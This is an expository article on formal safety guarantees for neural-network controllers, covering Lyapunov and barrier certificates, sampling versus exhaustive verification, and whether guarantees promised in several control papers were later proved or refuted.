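# How often promised formal guarantees in safety-critical machine learning get delivered

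## What a formal guarantee is and how papers postpone one

A formal guarantee is a mathematically proved statement that a system has a specified property whenever the stated assumptions hold. Engineers want such guarantees for systems whose failure can injure people, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. Machine learning makes them harder to get because a neural network's behaviour comes from data and a training procedure, so engineers have no list of rules to check.

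Two research fields work on the problem. Researchers in neural network verification build verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute a property of a trained network. Researchers in learning-based control train networks to steer vehicles and robots, and look for proofs that the steering is safe. Papers in both fields often present a method as safe while leaving all or part of the proof to later work. A guarantee is postponed when a paper or research programme announces, implies or needs it but leaves it to later work. To check whether anyone delivered it, one has to know fairly exactly what the missing proof needed to show.

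### Controllers, specifications and tests

A controller is a rule that turns the state of a machine into a command. If x is the state (position, speed, heading and so on), u is the command, and x' is the rate at which the state changes, then the machine obeys an equation x' = f(x, u), and the controller is a function u = π(x). Putting the controller into the equation gives the closed loop, x' = f(x, π(x)), in which each command changes the state and each new state determines the next command. In a learned controller, π is a neural network. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, describe two common ways to train one. The network can imitate an expert controller that is too slow to run on board, or it can improve by trial and error using a numerical reward.

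*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) analyses a learned controller for a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft's state is its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from a wing-mounted camera's image, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft moves according to p' = v sin θ and θ' = (v/L) tan φ, where the speed v is 5 metres per second and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres.

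A specification is the precise property that a proof is about. One specification for this aircraft is that it stays on the runway, and another is that it heads towards the centre. They are separate claims, since an aircraft that rolls along the runway's edge for ever satisfies only the demand to stay on it. A specification can also concern the network alone. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form:

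x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

Under a formal guarantee, every input to the network from one set must yield an output in another set. The best-known example is robustness, where every image within a small distance of a given image must get the same label as that image.

Testing runs the system on some cases, while a proof covers all of them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), says that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, and that formal verification gives one but scales badly. Statistical methods lie in between. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical rule that simplifies when no run fails. If the system is simulated from N randomly drawn starting states and every run stays safe, then with confidence 1 − β at most a share ε of the starting states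 is unsafe, provided that (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. Showing with 99.9999 per cent confidence that at most one starting state in a thousand is unsafe therefore takes 13,809 safe runs, which a laboratory can manage in simulation. The result still allows one starting state in a thousand to be unsafe, and it holds only for the time span simulated and for starting states drawn in the same way.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

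Proving directly that a closed-loop system is safe or stable would require following every trajectory from every starting state. Control theorists avoid this by using a certificate, a function that proves safety or stability once its properties are checked. Wang and colleagues explain that a certificate replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on single points, which is easier to check.

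A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. It works like a measure of energy that falls along every trajectory towards the target state. For a target g, a function V has to satisfy three conditions:

V(g) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every x other than g

V'(x) ≤ 0 for every x, where V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x))

The last line gives the rate at which V changes as the closed loop runs. If g is a resting point of the loop and all three conditions hold, a state that starts close enough to g stays close to it. If V' is strictly negative everywhere except at g, the state also converges to g.

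A barrier function certifies safety. Its sign marks off a region that the system never leaves. In the convention of Dawson and colleagues the region consists of the states with h(x) ≤ 0, and the condition is

h'(x) ≤ −α(h(x)) for every x,

where α is some strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the region h equals zero, so h' is zero or negative there and the state cannot cross. The region must also contain every permitted starting state and no unsafe state. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, with the safe region where h(x) ≥ 0 and the condition h' ≥ −α(h). The mathematics is the same, but a reader who compares papers has to watch for the switch.

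A small example shows both at work. Take a machine with one state that obeys x' = x + u. Without any command it runs away from zero: a state of 1 grows to about 2.7 in one unit of time. The controller u = −2x turns the equation into x' = x − 2x = −x. Now try V(x) = x². It is zero at zero and positive everywhere else, and the chain rule gives

V' = 2x · x' = 2x · (−x) = −2x²,

which is negative for every x except zero. Every trajectory therefore converges to zero, and the proof needed no simulation. The same loop has a barrier function, h(x) = x² − 1, which is zero or negative when x lies between −1 and 1. Its rate of change is also −2x². With α(h) = h the barrier condition reads −2x² ≤ 1 − x², and this is true for every x. A state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there.

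### Why a trained certificate is not yet a certificate

A student can guess V for a system with one state and a linear controller, but nobody has a general method for a drone or a car, so researchers use a second neural network as V or h. They sample points from the state space, measure how badly the network violates the conditions at each point, and train until the average violation is close to zero. Dawson and colleagues used 10,000 points in a worked example where the controller must balance a pendulum upright. They warn that even zero violation on the sample, which is statistical evidence, does not guarantee a valid certificate.

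Suppose that training gives the toy machine a slightly different controller. It gives no command while x lies within 0.1 of zero, u = −2x + 0.2 above that range, and u = −2x − 0.2 below it. (A network with two neurons can compute this function exactly.) Check V = x² at every multiple of one half from −2 to 2. V' is 0 at zero, −0.3 at 0.5, −1.6 at 1, −3.9 at 1.5 and −7.2 at 2, with the same values on the negative side. All nine samples satisfy the Lyapunov condition. But at x = 0.05 the controller gives no command, V' is +0.005, and the state drifts away from zero until it comes to rest at 0.2. The state 0.05 is a counterexample, a concrete input or state that breaks the claimed property. The barrier condition for h = x² − 1 still holds everywhere, so the controller is provably safe between −1 and 1 even though it is provably unstable at zero. Whether it "has a guarantee" therefore depends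 on the specification.

Samples can prove that V' is never positive if there is a limit on how fast V' changes between them. Suppose V' changes by at most L per unit of x, and neighbouring samples are 2τ apart. If V' ≤ −Lτ at every sample, then V' cannot rise above zero between them. For the faulty controller, L is 7.6 and τ is 0.25, so V' would have to be −1.9 or less at every sample. It is only −0.3 at 0.5, so the check is rightly inconclusive. But the check also fails for the correct controller u = −2x, where the threshold is −2 and V' at 0.5 is −0.5. A finer grid fixes most of this, but the check still fails near the target because V' is exactly zero there. A proof of this kind therefore has to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, which weakens the property.

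Verifiers can be described by their soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines both terms for a verifier that can answer true, false or unknown. The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers true, and complete if it answers true whenever the property holds. The grid check is sound but incomplete. So are many fast verifiers, which compute an outer bound on what a network can output. A property that holds for everything within the bound also holds for the network, but the bound may be too loose to prove a true property, as *FAME* (2026) explains.

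Soundness matters more than completeness here, because an "unknown" wastes time while a false "true" can put an unsafe system into use. The annual verification competition scores verifiers on this basis. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

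Even a sound verifier usually proves a statement about a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network in a vehicle rounds. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the one that runs. In a simple example from Szász and colleagues, a computer that uses one standard way of rounding and works from left to right gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

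### The network alone and the network in its loop

Open-loop verification checks only whether a network can produce an output in a forbidden set P from any input in a permitted set X. Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the vehicle or process that it controls over time. For the taxiing aircraft, an open-loop result might prove that no picture in a certain set leads to a steering angle above some limit. This would not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, because the steering angle changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next picture, and small errors can add up or cancel.

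Tools that verify the network alone do not simply extend to the closed loop. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018) explain in *Verisig* that those tools use constraints made of straight pieces, which cannot express the curved equations by which most machines move. Closed-loop methods instead compute a set containing every state the system could reach after one time step, then repeat the computation from that set. Each step adds some slack to keep the result sound. A controller that acts more often usually steers better, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that earlier methods could prove safety for a smaller part of the state space as the frequency rose, because more steps meant more slack. A region may therefore lack a proof because of the method's limits rather than because the aircraft is unsafe there.

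*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) states the premise of most of this research, which is that learned controllers do not inherently have closed-loop guarantees and that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. Because of this difficulty, authors have a common and respectable reason to publish a method before proving its guarantee.

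### Five ways to leave the proof for later

Confusion most often arises when a theorem assumes a valid certificate but the experiments use one that was only trained. The theorem has the form "if V is a valid certificate, the controller is safe", and even a flawless proof of it does not show that the trained V is valid. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) proved two theorems of this form and trained V on sampled points. They wrote in their supplement that they did not claim to have exhaustively verified the result.

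Some papers give a complete proof, but only for a toy or reduced system. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joined an aircraft taxiing controller to a second network that generates runway pictures, and verified the pair. The pictures were reduced from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and the generator replaced the real camera. The aircraft's operator would need a proof about the real camera, but there is not yet an accepted way to describe mathematically every picture it might take.

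A proof can also cover the neural network but not the control loop it runs in. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), a tutorial, observed that much of the recent formal work had treated networks in isolation, for example as image classifiers. A paper with such a proof postpones a guarantee if it draws a conclusion about the vehicle, but not if it claims only a property of the network.

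Page limits also lead some conference papers to state a theorem and leave its proof to a full version that may not appear. A proof in an appendix published with the paper is not postponed. For example, Dawson, Qin and colleagues prove both of their theorems in the supplement.

Finally, a funding programme can promise guarantees as a deliverable before anyone has a method. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a weak example. According to *Science of Safe AI*, it chose investigators in 2023 and 2024 to advance rigorous approaches to the safety of autonomous systems that learn. That wording commits the programme to research on the problem, but not to a proof for a particular system. A programme whose contract specifies the guarantee would be a stronger example.

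### Four outcomes, and what counts as a promise

A postponed guarantee can end in one of four ways.

- Completed: someone, whether or not an original author, later proved the same property for the same system.
- Completed for a reduced system: the later proof covers a smaller, retrained or simplified system, or a weaker property.
- Refuted: later checking found a counterexample to the promised property.
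- Open: a search found neither a later proof nor a refutation.

Suppose a paper had published the faulty toy controller and promised a proof that every state converges to zero. The state 0.05 is a counterexample. A proof that every state ends within 0.2 of zero would be sound and perhaps useful, but it would establish a weaker property. A proof for the retrained controller u = −2x would concern a different system. Either proof would belong under "completed for a reduced system". "Open" is the least informative label. It does not suggest that the property is false, and somebody may have written a proof without publishing it.

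The number of promises also depends on what counts as one. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues write that they know of no published method for learning barrier functions that tolerate measurement errors, and that they "anticipate" future work to close the gap. This is a forecast about the field rather than a promise, because nobody has committed to the work and no claim in the survey depends on it. Counting such remarks would fill the record with open cases that nobody had agreed to close.

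The 2021 paper by Dawson and colleagues contains both an open suggestion for future research and a postponed guarantee. They suggest that an interesting area for future work "might involve" using counterexamples to guide training, which anyone could take up. They also concede that good performance in simulation does not replace rigorous verification, which they "hope to revisit". Although "hope" is a soft word, this second statement postpones a guarantee because the missing verification is of their own certificate, and the safety that the paper claims for its controllers depends on it.

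## Learned barrier functions published before verification

The certificate that Dawson and colleagues trained in 2021 does two jobs at once. A robot usually has to reach a goal and avoid obstacles on the way, and a separate Lyapunov function and barrier function can demand contradictory commands. The authors therefore used a single function V for both. Like any Lyapunov function, V must be zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It must also be at most c on every state that the designer marks as safe and greater than c on every unsafe state, where c is a fixed threshold. And at every state x other than the goal, some command u must make V fall fast enough:

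V'(x, u) ≤ −λV(x), where λ is a positive constant.

The proof that such a function works is short. If the controller always picks a command that satisfies the condition, V falls along every trajectory. V starts at or below c in any safe state, so it never rises above c, and the machine never reaches an unsafe state, where V is above c. V also shrinks exponentially towards zero, which takes the machine to its goal. A second theorem covers machines whose mass or friction the designer knows only within limits. V' varies linearly with the uncertain quantity, so a command that satisfies the condition at both ends of the range also satisfies it in between.

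Both theorems assume a valid V, but each V in the paper was only a network trained on randomly drawn states (125,000 for a model car). The paper presents these networks for seven simulated machines, ranging from a Segway with four state variables to a quadrotor drone with nine, and does not claim that any of the networks was exhaustively verified.

The researchers did check for violations on two-dimensional slices of the state space. On a fine grid over one slice, the car's V rose at a rate of up to 0.0225 near the goal. They suspect that nothing could prevent this, because no single command holds the car exactly on a path of unknown curvature. The quadrotor's V rose at up to 0.00019. A more detailed car model showed no violation on its slice, but the researchers expected some on other slices, because the simulated car kept a small error. A slice without violations therefore proves little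 about the rest of the state space. The quadrotor's slice varied two of the nine variables and held the other seven at zero. The grid had about 1,000 points along each position axis, and one that fine over all nine variables would need some 10²⁷ points.

The paper's own measurements show that V already violated its conditions for at least two machines at publication, so nobody can later prove that those two functions are valid everywhere. Someone could still prove that the controlled machines stay safe and come close to their goals, which is what matters to a user.

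### What 100,000 samples can show

A year later, members of the same group took on a harder problem in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022), steering a robot through unknown surroundings with Lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby objects. Their barrier function h takes the scan as its input instead of the robot's position, so it still works when somebody moves the obstacles. At each state there must be a command that makes h at the next time step at most α times its present value, where 0 ≤ α < 1. If h is zero or negative now, that command keeps it so, and the robot stays safe. They proved that with valid certificates their controller avoids every obstacle and eventually reaches the goal if a safe path exists.

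The researchers trained the networks on 10,000 points, then checked the barrier condition at 100,000 sampled states. A suitable command existed at every one. They conceded that this "falls short of a formal proof".

A short calculation gives an idea of how far short. Suppose that violations fill a share p of the state space and that the draws are independent and uniform, which the authors do not state. By the same reasoning as for safe simulation runs, N draws all miss the violations with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is one part in 100,000, then 100,000 draws all miss with probability

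(1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

If a learned barrier function violates its conditions in one part in 100,000 of the sampled region, a check of 100,000 independent, uniformly drawn points would find no violations about 37 per cent of the time. If the violations fill one part in a million, the same check would miss them about 90 per cent of the time. Reducing the 37 per cent to 1 per cent would take about 460,000 draws.

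A region that fills one part in 100,000 of the state space can still be wide when there are many state variables. For a robot on a flat floor, whose state consists of two coordinates and a heading, a cube of that volume spans about 2 per cent of the range of each variable. With nine variables, as in the 2021 quadrotor, it spans 28 per cent of the range of every position, speed and angle. A violation could fill that cube, and 100,000 uniform draws would still miss it more than a third of the time.

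Even with a proof that h is valid, the Lidar robot's guarantee would be incomplete. The controller predicts the next scan by shifting and rotating the current one, which fails when a hidden object comes into view. The theory also leaves out sensor noise, which the authors hoped to cover in future work. They acknowledged that for both reasons the guarantees might not hold in practice.

The experiments support the controller better than the sampling supports the certificate. The robot never collided in 500 random simulated environments, while a conventional planner collided twice. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a collision support a collision rate below 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, in environments drawn the same way. A real robot also avoided an obstacle thrown into its path.

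### A violation with no volume

Sampling can also fail completely, whatever the number of samples. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables. It concerns networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The function that such a network computes consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. In the example the machine obeys

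x1' = x1 + u

x2' = −x1 + 5x2

and must stay within a distance of 3 from the centre. The proposed barrier function, which needs only four neurons, is

b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2|.

Here the safe side is b ≥ 0, the opposite of the sign convention in the Lidar paper. The states with b ≥ 0 form a diamond with corners at a distance of 1 from the centre, well inside the permitted disc. At each point on the diamond's edge, some command must keep b from falling.

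Near the top corner of the diamond, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the required command u depends on the side. To the right of the corner, b' = −u − 5x2, so u must be about −5 or lower. To the left, b' = 2x1 + u − 5x2, so u must be about 5 or higher. Commands in this example have no size limit, so a suitable one exists on each side, but no command meets both conditions at the corner itself. The state moves upwards there at a rate of 5 whatever u is, because u does not appear in the second equation. Every state in the diamond with x2 above one fifth drifts upwards until it leaves.

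The barrier function is therefore badly wrong, yet it passes the usual test, which uses the slope of b, at every state where that slope is defined. The test breaks down only on the creases, which have no area, so uniform random sampling has zero probability of landing on one, no matter how many states are drawn.

This problem does not directly apply to either Dawson paper. The 2021 networks use tanh neurons, whose output is a smooth S-shaped curve, so V has no creases. The Lidar networks use ReLU, but their condition compares h across a whole time step instead of using its slope.

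### Checking every piece

One advantage of a function made of finitely many flat pieces is that a computer can go through every piece. Zhang and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Cut the state space into boxes and compute a lower and an upper bound on b in each. If both bounds are positive or both are negative, the box cannot contain the edge b = 0, and the method drops it.
2. In each remaining box, find which neurons could switch on or off. Every combination of active neurons corresponds to one flat piece of b. A linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear formulas, removes the combinations that never touch the edge.
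3. For each remaining piece, search for an edge state where no permitted command keeps b from falling, and for an edge state outside the permitted region. An optimiser cannot easily search for the absence of a command. The authors therefore use Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, under which no command exists exactly when a certain set of multipliers does. The optimiser looks for the multipliers.
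4. Repeat the search wherever pieces meet. At such a state, some command must carry the machine into one of the adjoining pieces without lowering b there. This step catches the corner of the diamond.

If no search finds a counterexample, b is a valid barrier function. This result does not depend on a particular controller, since any controller that obeys the conditions is safe. By contrast, one obstacle-avoidance network for an aircraft failed an older kind of check because the aircraft's standard controller gave a bad command at one state. The barrier function was sound at that state, and a different command would have kept the aircraft safe.

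The cost grows quickly with the size of the network and, according to the authors, above all with the number of state variables. These are some of their results:

| System | State variables | Network | Pieces on the edge | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard test problem | 2 | 2 layers of 512 neurons | 1,150 | 620 |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 2 layers of 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 |
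| Spacecraft near a target | 6 | 3 layers of 8 | 270 | 89 |
| Spacecraft near a target | 6 | 3 layers of 16 | 32,937 | 1,763 |
| Spacecraft near a target | 6 | 3 layers of 32 | 207,405 | 13,906 |
| High-order test problem | 8 | 1 layer of 16 | 37 | 35 |

The largest spacecraft network took nearly four hours, 156 times as long as the smallest, though its layers are only four times as wide. General-purpose solvers were much slower and did not finish any of the aircraft networks within six hours.

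Zhang and colleagues trained all of these networks themselves. For the spacecraft, they used the Dawson group's open-source code and the training objective from the 2021 paper, so their result is good evidence that this method can produce a valid barrier function. The result does not cover the function that the 2021 paper reported for its own satellite. That satellite had four state variables and had to approach its target from a given direction, while the 2023 spacecraft has six and must keep within a certain distance. One network uses ReLU and the other uses tanh. The 2023 proof covers only safety, whereas V was also meant to bring the satellite to its goal.

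### Faster checks, and certificates that fail

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that the 2023 guarantee holds only if every optimisation finds its true optimum. Solvers often miss it when the machine's equations are nonlinear. The spacecraft's equations are linear, which turns some of the optimisations into linear programs whose true optimum solvers can find. The objection is therefore weaker for the spacecraft than for the aircraft.

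They also object to the amount of computation in step 4. If n pieces meet at a point, the method may have to examine 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten pieces. Ren and colleagues prove that checking the pieces one at a time is enough, as long as each check includes the piece's own border. They treat the controller as a fixed part of the machine, so only one command applies at each state. At the top of the diamond, that command would have to meet the conditions on both sides, and the check would correctly fail. The proof therefore covers only that controller, not every controller that obeys the conditions.

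Their program finds the first piece by taking one point inside the region and one outside, and halving the line between them until it reaches the edge. It then moves from each piece to its neighbours. In each piece, an optimiser looks for a violation, and if it finds none, a solver tries to prove that none exists. They tested the program on 24 networks for four systems with two to six state variables. It settled every case and found that seven of the networks were not valid barrier functions. The 2023 method could verify only five of the networks, and on the rest it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Because they chose the systems and network sizes, seven in 24 is weak evidence of how often learned barrier functions fail in general, but it is a reason not to trust one without verification. The new method was also slow, taking five and a half hours on a six-variable system with a single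 layer of 20 neurons.

Neither method handles tanh networks, which have no linear pieces to list. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. For each triangle, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's value, its slope and the machine's equations. Combining these gives a lower bound on the left side of the barrier condition. If that bound is high enough, the condition holds throughout the triangle. If the corresponding upper bound proves a violation, the function is invalid. Otherwise the program splits the triangle at its longest edge and tries again.

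For a network with two layers of 64 neurons on one benchmark, this took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for a general-purpose solver. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The slowest case required three million regions and took 36 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

This is the closest match to the 2021 functions, which typically had two layers of 64 tanh neurons. The 2025 benchmarks include a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the same number as the 2021 Segway and satellite. Anyone who still has the trained weights for those two machines could plausibly try to verify the safety half of V. The method would need adapting, because V is a sum of squares of the network's last layer and because Vertovec and colleagues leave the proof that a machine reaches its goal to future work. Vertovec and colleagues also trained their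 own networks.

The Lidar function is even harder to verify. It depends on the nearest of many scan points, so a proof would need a mathematical description of every scan the robot might receive, and therefore of every arrangement of obstacles.

### Checking only the states ahead

Most of the effort in a full verification goes into states that the machine never visits. If a check needs 100 grid points along each axis, six state variables require 10¹² points for the whole space, but only about 100 along a single path. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the certificate while the machine runs. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within a set time and verifies the certificate there. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning and a backup controller can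 take over. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu prove that if each check finishes before the next observation, passing it means that the certificate's conditions hold along the machine's path for that set time.

They tested the monitor on a satellite task adapted from the 2021 Dawson paper, with six state variables and ReLU networks they chose themselves. A conventional verifier passed the two smallest networks in 50 and 253 seconds. It gave no result within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, and it rejected one with 16 layers of 16 neurons in six seconds. The monitor also raised warnings on the rejected network, in 5 of 323 runs with a prediction horizon of 4 seconds and in 181 with a horizon of 20 seconds. Its average computing time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

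The resulting guarantee is weaker than that of a valid barrier function, which shows in advance that the machine will never leave the safe region, because the monitor shows only that the certificate holds for the next few seconds. If the monitor can't show this, it switches to a backup controller, which needs its own safety argument. According to the paper, the backup may act too late if the machine is already close to leaving the region.

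### Can a flawed certificate be good enough?

Both Dawson papers defend their unverified functions with the theory of "almost Lyapunov functions", which Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky published in 2020. Under this theory, V may rise in a few small regions without much harm, because the machine soon leaves them and V starts falling again. The machine may overshoot for a while, so the region with a guarantee shrinks a little. In the main text of the 2021 paper, Dawson and colleagues write that the theory "applies" to their functions, but in the supplement they write only that it "may generalize" to the combined kind of certificate they use. The supplement's wording is safer because they don't prove the extension.

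The measured violations support the defence. On the slice examined, the quadrotor's V rose by at most 0.00019 per second, and the threshold for unsafe states was 10. At that rate V would take almost an hour and a half to rise by 1, and the drone would have to stay in the region where the violations occur all that time. The car's violations were near the goal, where V is close to zero and far from its threshold. If the rest of the state space looks like these slices, the machines are probably safe.

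But the defence needs a limit on the violations everywhere, and even a very thin violation can matter. One example is a system with x' = −x except near 0.8, where x' climbs smoothly to just above zero and then drops back. V = x² rises only in the band where x' is positive, which can be arbitrarily narrow. Yet a state that starts at 1 comes to rest at the band's outer edge instead of continuing to zero. Around the band is a wider stretch where V falls more slowly than V' ≤ −λV requires, because x' changes gradually. A theorem about small violations therefore has to count these slow stretches as well. The 2021 plots leave them out, because they show a violation only where V rose.

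Using the theory properly requires proving an upper limit on the size of every region where V misses its required rate, and a limit on how fast that rate changes. This is itself a verification problem. It may be easier than proving that no violation exists, but samples and slices do not solve it. Size is also the wrong measure for functions with creases, since the violation in the diamond example has no area and still lets trajectories from a large part of the region escape.

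The simulations give the defence some support, but less than their headline figures suggest. In 2021 the nine-variable quadrotor stayed safe in 100 per cent of trials, but every trial began from the same state and only the drone's mass varied. The same holds for a second drone, which hovered near the ground. A simpler quadrotor that had to fly around obstacles reached its goal without a collision in 83 per cent of trials. That figure does not separate collisions from failures to reach the goal, so it does not prove the controller unsafe, but it is well below what the theorem would guarantee if V were valid.

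The experiments also differ from the theorem. For several machines, the controller could violate the condition on V and incur a penalty, so that it always had a command to give. With a finite penalty, it may violate the condition slightly even when a command that satisfies it exists. A proof about V alone would not cover such a controller.

Henzinger and colleagues conclude from their satellite runs that even an incorrect certificate may be enough in limited parts of the state space. With the rejected network, 142 of the 323 runs produced no warning at the longest horizon. A user would need to identify those parts of the state space before relying on such a certificate.

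### The original networks

None of the four later verification papers checks a network from either Dawson paper, so both cases are unresolved on this evidence. Other work may have checked the original networks.

The 2021 paper could arguably be given either of two other labels. Its own plots contain counterexamples to the claim that V meets its conditions everywhere, so a strict reader could call that claim refuted. But users need the controlled machine to be safe, and these papers contain no counterexample to that. A generous reader could instead count the spacecraft proof by Zhang and colleagues as completion for a reduced system. That work used the same training recipe on a similar problem, but with a different task and a new network, and it corresponds to only one of the seven machines.

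The Lidar paper's status is less debatable because none of these papers proves the barrier function valid, extends the theory to sensor noise, or finds a collision that would refute it.

Research on learned barrier functions has continued. Chuchu Fan, the last author of both Dawson papers, also co-wrote the overview by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues prefer learning-based methods for machines with many state variables, and describe learned barrier functions as computationally efficient but dependent on an existing controller. They also note that calling a function a certificate does not mean anyone can verify it efficiently. The exact methods of 2023 and 2025 slow down most on machines with many state variables.

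## Learned Lyapunov functions and the verification that followed

Work on learned Lyapunov functions has a better record of delivering promised guarantees than work on barrier functions, partly because an early paper put a solver inside the training procedure. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V together and stopped only when the solver could find no state that violated the Lyapunov conditions. Later papers usually date the work to 2019, when it was presented at a conference.

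### A learner and a falsifier

The procedure alternates between two programs. The learner starts with a small tanh network with random weights as V and a standard linear controller calculated from a straight-line approximation of the machine near its target. It draws a few hundred states and computes a penalty from three terms: how far V falls below zero, how far V' rises above zero, and the square of V at the target. Gradient descent then adjusts the controller and V to reduce the penalty.

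The falsifier is dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. With the target at zero, it looks for a state x with

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0).

Like some of the barrier-function checks, dReal bounds the functions over boxes and splits any box where the bounds are inconclusive, as Hu, Liu and Wang explain in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (2026). Any counterexample dReal finds goes into the learner's training set, and training resumes. If dReal proves that no counterexample exists, the procedure ends.

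For an inverted pendulum, this gave a V that is valid up to a distance of 6 from the target, counting angle and angular speed together. The method also produced functions for a vehicle following a path (two state variables), a robot with two joints (four) and a hovering ducted fan (six). Checking took much less time than learning, with the falsifier using about 2 per cent of the run time for the pendulum and 7 per cent for the robot.

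The guarantee from a valid V covers a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the machine converges to its target without leaving the set. Other states in the checked domain are not necessarily safe, because the machine might leave the domain before V has fallen far. Chang and colleagues used a region of the form V(x) ≤ β that lies wholly inside the domain.

### What the solver did not prove

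Like the grid check in the first section, the solver has to leave out a small ball around the target, which is the purpose of the condition x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε. Chang and colleagues describe the excluded states as physically insignificant. For the pendulum ε was 0.04, which by their formula gives a radius of 0.2, or about 11 degrees for a pendulum at rest. (Their pseudocode calls ε itself the radius, which would make it about 2 degrees.)

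V always falls outside the ball, so the machine must come close to the target and stay close, but it does not have to converge to it. For example, the faulty toy controller from the first section, which lets a state of 0.05 drift to 0.2, would pass a check that excluded everything within 0.25 of zero.

The solver's numerical tolerance, δ, can cause false alarms but does not invalidate its proofs. When dReal reports that no counterexample exists, none does, but a counterexample it reports may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions. For the ducted fan and robots with several joints, however, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" to avoid problems in dReal. This weakens the guarantee, because the solver proved the relaxed conditions instead of the original ones.

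The controllers were also almost always linear, so the neural network in the title was mainly the certificate. Proving stability for neural network controllers remained to be done.

### Neural controllers

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, did this two years later. Their networks use leaky ReLU neurons, which shrink a negative input instead of replacing it with zero. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe such a network exactly, with one yes-or-no variable to record which side of zero each neuron is on. Time moves in steps, so the condition on V' becomes

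V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) ≤ −κV(xₜ), where κ is a positive constant.

The solver searches a box for the state that violates this condition most. If the worst violation is zero and occurs only at the target, the condition holds throughout the box, and the check does not have to exclude a ball around the target.

The disadvantage is that the machine's own equations must also consist of linear pieces. Dai and colleagues therefore trained another network to imitate the machine, and their proof applies to that network. Its mean squared error was around one in a million for a pendulum and for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane (six state variables). For a full quadrotor with twelve variables, the error was about a hundred times larger, because a more accurate network would have been too big for the solver. When they simulated the full quadrotor with its original equations, V sometimes rose. The quadrotor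 still reached its target every time, but this does not follow from the proof. In the terms used here, the twelve-variable guarantee was completed for a reduced system.

Training and verification together took up to three hours for the pendulum, a day for the planar quadrotor and three days for the full quadrotor.

### Larger regions and partial observation

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) removed the imitation network. They used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that also bounds and splits boxes but is designed for neural networks, and extended it to handle sines and cosines. This let it work on the machine's own equations, though still in time steps.

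Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box and then took the largest region V(x) < ρ that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues require that, for each state in the box, either V falls and the next state is still in the box, or V(x) is at least ρ. The verifier no longer has to prove anything about states outside the region, and the region may extend to the sides of the box.

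In a small example from their paper, a state with two variables shrinks by a tenth at each step, V is the squared distance from zero, and both variables lie between −1 and 1. Every state in this square converges to zero. The older method certifies only the largest circle that fits in the square, which covers 79 per cent of its area, while the new one certifies the whole square. The change was essential for the planar quadrotor, because under the old requirement a quick search found counterexamples throughout training.

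The new method also allowed output feedback, in which the controller receives measurements instead of the full state. A second network estimates the state, and the method treats the estimation errors as additional state variables. In one test, the planar quadrotor had to hold its height using six lidar rays. The ground is flat, so each reading depends only on the drone's height and tilt, which makes the task easier than the Lidar robot's.

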